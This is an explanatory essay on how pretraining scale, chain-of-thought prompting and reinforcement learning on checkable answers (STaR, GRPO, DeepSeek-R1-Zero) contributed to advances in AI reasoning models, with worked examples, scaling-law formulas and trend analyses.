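# How scale, new methods and research judgement produced breakthroughs in AI reasoning

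## Reasoning models and what counts as a breakthrough

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought, meaning the intermediate steps towards an answer, before it answers. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and most other leading developers followed within a year. In 2022, language models still failed many school arithmetic problems. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its reasoning models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

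People usually attribute this rise to computing power, data, training methods, or the judgement of the researchers who chose what to try. Comparing these explanations requires defining some terms and deciding what counts as a breakthrough.

### How developers build a reasoning model

Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a small problem that can serve as an example for every stage: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? Solving it means listing eight primes and doing seven additions, with running totals of 5, 10, 17, 28, 41, 58 and 77.

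The first stage is pretraining. A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers run it over a very large body of text, 14.8 trillion tokens in the case of DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and keep adjusting the parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. They track progress by the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token:

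L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token *i* | all tokens before *i*)

Suppose the text reads "10 + 7 =" and the next token is "17". A model that gives "17" a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum at that point, and one that gives it 0.9 adds 0.11, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats loss and perplexity as equivalent in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The loss is useful for assigning credit because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

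Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text. Given the question about primes, it may continue with 77, a wrong number, or another exam question. Everything developers do to the model afterwards is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example questions paired with good answers. For the primes question, a good answer lists the primes, adds them up and states the total. The model learns this format but still makes arithmetic mistakes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts the problem many times, a short program compares each final number with 77, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For programming problems, the code must pass a set of tests. Developers vary the order of these stages. Some skip most of the reinforcement learning and instead train the model on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, which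 is called distillation.

Once the model is in use, its parameters stay fixed. It produces an answer one token at a time, and each token requires computation. The chain of thought for the prime sum takes a few dozen tokens. Lambert writes that on hard problems, a chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens before any answer appears.

### Reasoning as success on dependent steps

The prime sum is a modest reasoning problem because each addition uses the previous total, so an error at 28 carries into every later total. This suggests defining reasoning operationally as success on problems that need several dependent steps. OpenAI applies the same standard to mathematics, observing that a long argument works only if the reasoning holds together from beginning to end. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it completes *n* steps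 with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, it gets all seven additions right about 70% of the time and completes a hundred-step argument less than 1% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the hundred-step argument about 90% of the time. Real models sometimes catch their own errors, so the formula is only a rough approximation, but it shows how a gradual improvement in reliability can look like a sudden new ability.

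Whether any of this is "real" reasoning is still disputed, and the operational definition does not settle the question. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a critique by Apple researchers, who reported a "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions, and contrasts it with the gold medals that reasoning models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

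### A break in the trend

"Breakthrough" has two meanings, and an advance can fit one without fitting the other. The word can mean a trend break, a point at which some measure of ability starts to rise faster than before. It can also mean a foundational method, a new technique that later work builds on.

The best-known candidate for a trend break comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, computes from 41 benchmarks. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models answer nearly every question correctly. The ECI avoids this problem by using a statistical method from educational testing to link benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them. Models score higher for doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that scores are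 meaningful only relative to each other. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts.

Epoch AI looked for a change in the rate of progress among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had set a new top score and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the change in slope. The best fit put the change at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, a speed-up that Epoch rounds to 90%. When Epoch resampled its data 2,000 times, the two connected lines fitted better than a single straight line in 80 to 90% of cases, depending on the criterion. The 90% interval for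 the speed-up is wide, with the later rate between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one.

The spring date for the change in slope is odd because its 90% interval, March 2023 to August 2024, ends before OpenAI had released any reasoning model. The shape of the fitted curve probably explains part of this. On 12 September 2024, the top score jumped from 130.0 to 136.6 with o1-mini. The curve consists of two lines that must meet, so it cannot show a jump and instead starts the steeper line early. Later figures from Epoch AI allow a rough check, with separate lines for reasoning models, at 14 points a year, and other models, at 6. Extended backwards, these lines cross in early February 2024, so a September jump would produce a change in slope at about the spring date.

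Reasoning models do not account for all of the improvement, though. The top score among non-reasoning models hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 (127.6). It then rose ten points by the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and some of that rise came before o1. The flat year may be partly noise, since Epoch's interval for GPT-4 spans more than nine points. Still, reasoning models seem to have brought a jump in scores and faster improvement afterwards, and some other improvement seems to have been under way a few months earlier.

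Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) put the finding to a harder test. It compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted later data on four measures. Progress had sped up on three of them (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks). On those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, though several smoothly accelerating curves came close. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not emphasised. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

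*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection, suggesting that the acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon may come from a measurement artefact that the two share. The spacing of ECI points depends on modelling assumptions, much as the spacing of IQ points does. Stretching the upper part of the scale would create a speed-up by itself, which is a good reason to distrust the exact ratio of 1.85. (Epoch AI has since changed the model behind the index, moving to a Bayesian version in November 2026.) The objection casts less doubt on whether something happened in September 2024, when new models scored far above their predecessors on the same tests.

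Whether a trend has broken also depends on the measure used. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The ECI shows no similar acceleration so far. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, almost exactly the score predicted by the straight line for reasoning models, which begins in 2024 and was fitted to releases up to June. Early 2026 therefore looks like a breakthrough in pretraining when judged by loss, but not when judged by the ECI.

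### A method that came before the curve

One foundational method, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), dates from 2022. Researchers had a model write out its steps on problems with known answers, kept the attempts that ended correctly, and trained the model on those. On the prime sum, that would mean keeping the chains of thought that end in 77. Lambert counts STaR among the earliest efforts to train language models on checkable problems, and notes that it approximates a standard reinforcement learning update. Related work followed in 2023 and 2024, including VinePPO, which rewarded a model for correct answers to mathematics problems and gave no partial credit.

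The main ingredients of a reasoning model had thus been published two years before any effect from such a model appeared in the ECI. Lambert attributes the delay to early methods that either did not scale as far as the later ones or improved mathematics and code but weakened other abilities. Several accounts that Lambert draws on add that the base models were not strong enough for this kind of training until about 2024. Lambert describes the change that came with o1 as mostly a reallocation of effort between the stages of training, although it had a large effect on the trend.

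Much of the breakthrough dates to 2022 if we judge by methods, but to 2024 if we judge by trends. Judging by methods requires hindsight. Nobody could have known in 2022 that STaR was foundational, because that depended on what others went on to build. Even in hindsight, a resemblance between an early paper and a later success doesn't prove that one led to the other. A break in a trend is easier to date, but dating it doesn't explain what caused it.

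### Four candidate causes

The possible causes of a breakthrough are compute, data, methods and judgement. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out. Developers use it for four purposes, which need to be considered separately.

Pretraining compute is roughly six operations per parameter per token. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion parameters active on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, this is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Reinforcement learning compute is used to generate attempts, check them and update the model. A finished model uses inference compute to answer, and the amount grows with the length of the chain of thought and the number of answers sampled. Researchers use experiment compute to try out ideas, most of which never reach a released model.

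DeepSeek made its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, by training V3 further. Ege Erdil estimates in Epoch's data that V3 took 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain and 0.12 × 10²⁴ in its original post-training, and that a further 0.61 × 10²⁴ went into training R1 from it. The further training added about 18% to the training compute, and the ECI score rose from 133.1 to 139.7, about as much as non-reasoning models gained in a year. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the extra training, since R1 also uses far more inference compute on each answer. For most models, it is much less certain how compute was divided between training stages. For Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, Epoch could only assume that the additional post-training used between 1% and 100% as much compute as the original Kimi K2. None of these estimates includes experiment compute.

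Data means the text used in pretraining, the worked examples used in fine-tuning and the checkable problems used in reinforcement learning. Lambert considers the variety and depth of those problems central to progress in reinforcement learning. Methods are procedures, such as the rule for updating parameters or the order of the training stages. Research judgement is the ability to choose, before seeing results, which ideas deserve scarce people and compute. It does not appear in a table of operations, but it can partly replace experiment compute because a group that guesses well needs fewer trials.

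Epoch notes that over the same few months developers increased inference compute, relied more on reinforcement learning and began releasing models that write out their reasoning. Because these changes happened together, a single curve cannot show how much each contributed.

### Main steps, 2021 to 2026

Most of the model release dates in this chronology come from Epoch's data. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) dates the summer 2026 batch of mathematics results. Aaronson counts ten open problems in that batch in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, and describes the October release in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

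- October 2021: OpenAI publishes GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems.
- November 2021: Google researchers publish the scratchpad method.
- January 2022: Google researchers publish chain-of-thought prompting.
- March 2022: STaR appears.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview and o1-mini.
- November 2024: the Tülu 3 paper introduces the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".
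- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1 with open weights.
- 16 April 2025: OpenAI releases o3.
- July 2025: models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- 7 August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5.
- February 2026: the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models starts to fall about seven times faster.
- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announces the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture.
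- By 2 August 2026: an internal OpenAI model solves ten more open problems.
- September 2026: OpenAI releases a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.
- 6 October 2026: OpenAI releases 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.
- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announces a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
- 4 December 2026: Anthropic publishes its pretraining loss curve.

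## What larger pretrained models contributed

One explanation of how reasoning models began is that most of their ability came from pretraining. Language models predict text better as developers give them more parameters, text and compute. On this account, the predictions eventually became good enough for a model to work through a multi-step problem to the end, although nobody had trained it to do that. Later prompts and training methods would then be forms of elicitation, meaning ways to make a model use an ability it already had. The evidence is an equation for the loss and a group of experiments from 2021 and 2022, when the largest models had a few hundred billion parameters.

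### The scaling law for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law, a curve on which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For compute, with the model size chosen to make the best use of it, the law is:

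L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the pretraining compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how developers split it into tokens. Ten times more compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. A model with a loss of 2.5 would drop to 2.23, and its perplexity would fall from about 12 to about 9. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. Similar laws held for parameters alone (with an exponent of 0.076) and for data alone (0.095). The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered.

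A pure power law can't continue forever, because it heads towards zero, and even a perfect predictor cannot know which word a writer will choose next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens. A, B, α and β are positive constants that the researchers estimated from the training runs. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed compute budget can lower one of the last two terms only by raising the other.

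Ten times more compute reduces only those two terms. Suppose, for illustration, that E is 1.7, the other two terms add up to 0.5, and both exponents are 0.3. If N and D each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, the 0.5 shrinks to 0.35 and the loss falls from 2.20 to 2.05, a drop of about 7%.

The two groups disagreed about how to use extra compute. For a tenfold increase, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. This advice led to very large models such as GPT-3, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow equally. They attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers lower this rate over the course of a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, which distorted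 comparisons between short and long runs. Most of their models were also small. To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for their fit.

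Chinchilla makes it harder to credit scale alone, because a better training method produced a better model from the same compute, though finding that method also required scale. The February 2026 post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the flaw in the earlier method wasn't corrected until 2022 because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and because exposing it required many expensive runs.

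Neither formula includes a term for reasoning. The loss falls smoothly, and the curve doesn't show when a model starts to solve word problems.

### Writing out the steps

A Transformer, the type of network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot spend more computation on a harder problem if it must answer immediately. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) got around this by having models write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1 and that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, then answers 86.

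They fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad solved the task, while models without one failed at every size. On longer sums, of nine and ten digits, only the models with a scratchpad made progress, and they improved with size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) put the critical size at about 40 million parameters, so a model trained on the exact procedure did not need to be large by the standards of the time.

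Nye and colleagues also tried a 137-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning, giving it four worked examples in the prompt. The scratchpad raised its accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%. But after the model was trained on only 374 human-written Python tasks, the scratchpad lowered its accuracy at predicting the programs' outputs from 10% to 5%.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, dropped the training and left the model's parameters unchanged. They wrote eight example problems with solutions in ordinary sentences and put them before each new question. For comparison, they used the same examples with only the final answers. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the answer-only examples, but after the worked examples it subtracted 20, added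 6 and got the correct answer, 9.

The table shows scores on GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems, for OpenAI's GPT-3 (in versions further trained to follow instructions) and Google's LaMDA and PaLM.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
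| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Small models did slightly worse when they wrote out the steps, producing text that was fluent but illogical. Large models did much better. PaLM scored 56.9%, beating the previous record of 55%, which had required fine-tuning GPT-3 and adding a second model to check its answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues put the threshold for this improvement at around 100 billion parameters, although writing out the steps had already tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion.

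The gains also depended on how many steps a problem needed. On problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with either prompt. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, its score rose from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Two control experiments with LaMDA help explain the effect. When the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra tokens without any content, it scored 6.4% on GSM8K, no better than when it gave only the answer. When it gave its reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%. The benefit seems to have come from writing intermediate results before the answer.

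In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed even the worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then asked it for the final answer. This raised the score of a large version of GPT-3 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. PaLM's score with the added sentence also rose with size, from 2.4% at 8 billion parameters to 10.5% at 62 billion and 43.0% at 540 billion. The wording mattered too. On MultiArith, "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-3's score from 17.7% to 78.7%, but with "Abrakadabra!" it scored only 15.5%.

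This is good evidence that the sentence elicited an ability the model already had, since one short sentence can hardly teach arithmetic. It does not show that the ability came from pretraining alone. Kojima and colleagues tested three versions of the largest GPT-3 on MultiArith with the same sentence. The original scored 19.0%, and two later versions with further training scored 47.8% and 78.7%. OpenAI had not published the details of the training data, so the experiment cannot show what caused the difference, but it was probably not the number of parameters.

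### The dispute over emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases and called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until it reached 13 billion parameters, when its score rose sharply. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed. If abilities arrive like this, researchers cannot predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

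In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the scoring creates the jump. Exact-match scoring gives a model one point if every part of the answer is right and nothing otherwise. A model with accuracy *p* per step earns the point on a ten-step problem with probability *p*¹⁰, by the formula for dependent steps. The table shows how this probability changes as accuracy per step rises evenly from 80% to 95%.

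| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of ten | Problems with all ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 85% | 8.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The middle column rises by equal amounts, while the last column gains 9 points, then 15, then 25, and ends more than five times as high as it began. A model with 50% accuracy per step solves only about one problem in a thousand. On a test of 100 questions it would most likely score zero, and a reader would conclude that it lacked the ability completely.

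Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and all-or-nothing multiple choice.

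The reply explains much of the suddenness, but it doesn't dispute that larger models perform better. "With bigger models, you get better performance," Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. In mathematics, the strict score is the one that matters, because a proof with one false step out of ten is invalid. Smooth improvement on each step is also not enough by itself to forecast that score. Wei, Tay and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved steadily while the scores stayed flat, and they could not predict from the loss when the scores would rise sharply.

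The same arithmetic may explain why writing out the steps lowered small models' accuracy. Suppose a model that answers directly gets 5% of ten-step problems right. A chain of thought does better only if *p*¹⁰ is above 0.05, which requires more than 74% accuracy per step. Below that level, each extra step mainly adds another chance of error. Gradual improvement in accuracy per step would therefore produce a threshold above which the method improves results.

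Some evidence suggests that not every jump is an artefact of scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models stayed at chance on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. The pattern remained when the researchers measured the probability assigned to the correct option, which can rise smoothly. The Brier score, another continuous measure, gave less clear evidence because it also improved while the loss was still above 2.2. Scores on GSM8K began to rise at about the same loss, but the researchers did not repeat the continuous test for this benchmark.

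Later work points in the same direction. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that continuous scoring smooths some of the jumps but not others. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into two groups, one with the ability and one without it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. Those models were small, so abrupt changes don't seem to be limited to large models.

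The dispute matters less than it first appears for step-by-step prompting. Whether the steps improved smoothly or suddenly as models grew, those written by the small models of 2022 were too unreliable for prompting to help.

### From better compression to better reasoning

Compression is often used to explain why predicting text should produce reliable reasoning steps. A program that uses a model's predictions to compress text needs −log₂ *p* bits for a token the model gave probability *p*. Averaged over all tokens, this is the model's loss in different units, so a lower loss means a smaller file. Much of what helps with compression is superficial, such as spelling and common phrases. But text also contains sums, programs and arguments, and a model that can work out the result of an unfamiliar sum will compress it better than one that can only guess. As models learn the easy patterns, further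 compression should depend increasingly on harder ones like these.

The argument is plausible, but the pressure it describes is weak. If one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and a model learns to give these tokens a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1, its average loss falls by only 0.0022. The model could reduce its loss far more by learning facts or imitating style, and a large improvement in reasoning could barely change the average.

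In practice, models that compress text better have also tended to score higher on tests. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how many bits per character 31 public models used to compress recent web text, code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks. The researchers chose new text to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on it. Average scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each of the three areas. The relationship held across developers, model sizes and several network designs.

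Huang and colleagues' finding has limits as an explanation of reasoning. They chose only well-trained models, whose abilities had probably already appeared, so the linear relationship they found between compression and ability is compatible with a threshold among weaker models. They also studied base models, because fine-tuning changes which text a model predicts well, so their results can't show what post-training adds. The correlation also doesn't show that compression causes ability, since developers who train on more and better text may improve both.

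Du and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the loss. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text, with the same tokens and network design, and tested them on 12 benchmarks throughout training. At the same loss, models of different sizes got the same scores, including on GSM8K. A small model trained for longer could match a larger one trained for less time. Size seems to have mattered because it lowered the loss, and more data could also lower it.

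### Whether scale was necessary or sufficient

Scale alone was not enough for the first step. The largest PaLM solved 17.9% of GSM8K problems with answer-only examples, and the same model solved 56.9% with worked examples. Wei, Wang and colleagues wrote that increasing model size alone "has not proved sufficient" for such tasks. Models of similar size also gained very different amounts from worked examples, which added 31 points to the score of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 but only 8 points to that of the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA.

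It is harder to say whether scale was necessary. No model in the table with fewer than 62 billion parameters gained from chain-of-thought prompting, but those experiments varied the prompt, not the training. Other apparent thresholds have moved when researchers changed the training. Wei, Tay and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Another group soon got the same benefit in smaller models with a different design. A model with 40 million parameters could do long addition once its training data showed the steps.

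Small models have since passed many levels of performance that once required large ones. The 2026 post on algorithmic progress attributes this mainly to distillation, which still needs a large model to produce the training text.

To solve varied word problems through prompting alone, the models of 2022 needed enough pretraining to make their individual steps fairly reliable. Developers at the time reached that level mainly by building very large models, but a large number of parameters was not necessary in itself. Even with the best chain-of-thought prompt, PaLM failed more than four in ten school problems.

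## Reinforcement learning on chains of thought

Unlike prompting, the method behind o1 changed the model's parameters. The model generated chains of thought, and training reinforced what worked. According to OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 12%. Accuracy rose smoothly with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute o1 used on each answer.

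OpenAI published very little about the algorithm. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside reconstruction, infers that o1 has no separate search program and that reinforcement learning made the model better at searching within its own chain of thought. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a detailed paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, and *Nature* published a revised version that September. Most public knowledge of how this training works comes from that paper and from experiments on small open models.

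### Training on checked answers before o1

An early approach trained a second model to judge the solver's work, rather than using those judgements to train the solver. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on about 7,500 school problems from GSM8K. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final number, and trained a "verifier" to predict the marks. On a new problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest verifier score. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. But with a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy improved only up to about 400 candidate solutions and then fell, probably because a wider search turned up more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

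STaR used the check to train the solver itself. Its developers kept the chains of thought that reached correct answers. For each problem the model failed, they gave it the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led there. They then trained the model on both kinds of reasoning and repeated the cycle. *STaR* (2022) reports that the model must already succeed sometimes for this to work, a limit that recurs throughout this line of work. GPT-2 could not get started even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions caused a different problem, because bad reasoning often reached the right answer by chance and was rewarded.

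One remedy for lucky guesses is to grade the steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong, and trained a verifier on those marks.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training rule that DeepSeek later used for R1. GRPO raised the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on worked solutions, from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These gains were useful but much smaller than the difference between GPT-4o and o1. The rewards still came from a trained model, which the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) traces to a process called Math-Shepherd.

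### One training update

Take the sum of the primes below 20 again, and suppose that the developer samples eight answers, of which two end in 77. A short program gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how well an answer did compared with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A right answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

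The sizes depend on how hard the problem is for the model at that moment.

| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

Training strongly reinforces a correct answer when most of the eight answers are wrong. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem because the answers all score the same. Training therefore depends on problems that the model solves some of the time.

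The full objective, which training tries to increase, also limits how far a single update can go. It is the average over the group of:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ

ρᵢ is the probability of answer *i* under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones, so it starts at 1. The clip function holds ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the objective stops rewarding a right answer for becoming more probable once ρᵢ reaches 1.2. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first stage of training R1, which is a very loose limit, because a tight one stopped many tokens from contributing to the update. Dᵢ is a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model, and β sets its weight. For R1-Zero, β was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the earlier copy every 400 steps, so the model could drift a long way.

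This is a crude way to assign credit, because the reward covers the answer as a whole. An answer that reaches 77 through two mistakes that cancel out is reinforced as much as one with no mistakes. Over many samples, though, bad steps should appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is designed to be more precise. It trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. That is hard with a long chain of thought, because later steps may revise or contradict earlier ones. GRPO replaces the second network with the group average, which saves a lot of memory but does not seem to produce much better models. In DeepSeek's own comparison, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but came close after tuning. *Does Reinforcement Learning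 Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and found only slight differences. GRPO's particular formula therefore deserves less credit for the breakthrough than its fame suggests.

### The R1-Zero experiment

With R1-Zero, DeepSeek tested reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3, without supervised fine-tuning first. The researchers suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. They used a short template to tell the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Fixed rules gave one reward for a correct answer and another for using the tags, but did not grade the reasoning itself.

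At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The gains were largest on hard problems. On MATH, accuracy at the top difficulty level rose from about 55% to 90%, while the three easiest levels reached 90 to 95% early and stayed there.

The chains of thought also grew steadily longer, although the model was not rewarded for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek's paper presents this as the model's "self-evolution" and highlights an "aha moment", when an intermediate version stopped partway through its algebra and started again.

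Some of this change was due more to the researchers than that description suggests. They raised the cap on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000, at about the time the cap rose.

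The base model had also already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether reinforcement learning needed such material, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed. The trained version scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, so copying o1's style cannot explain the whole effect.

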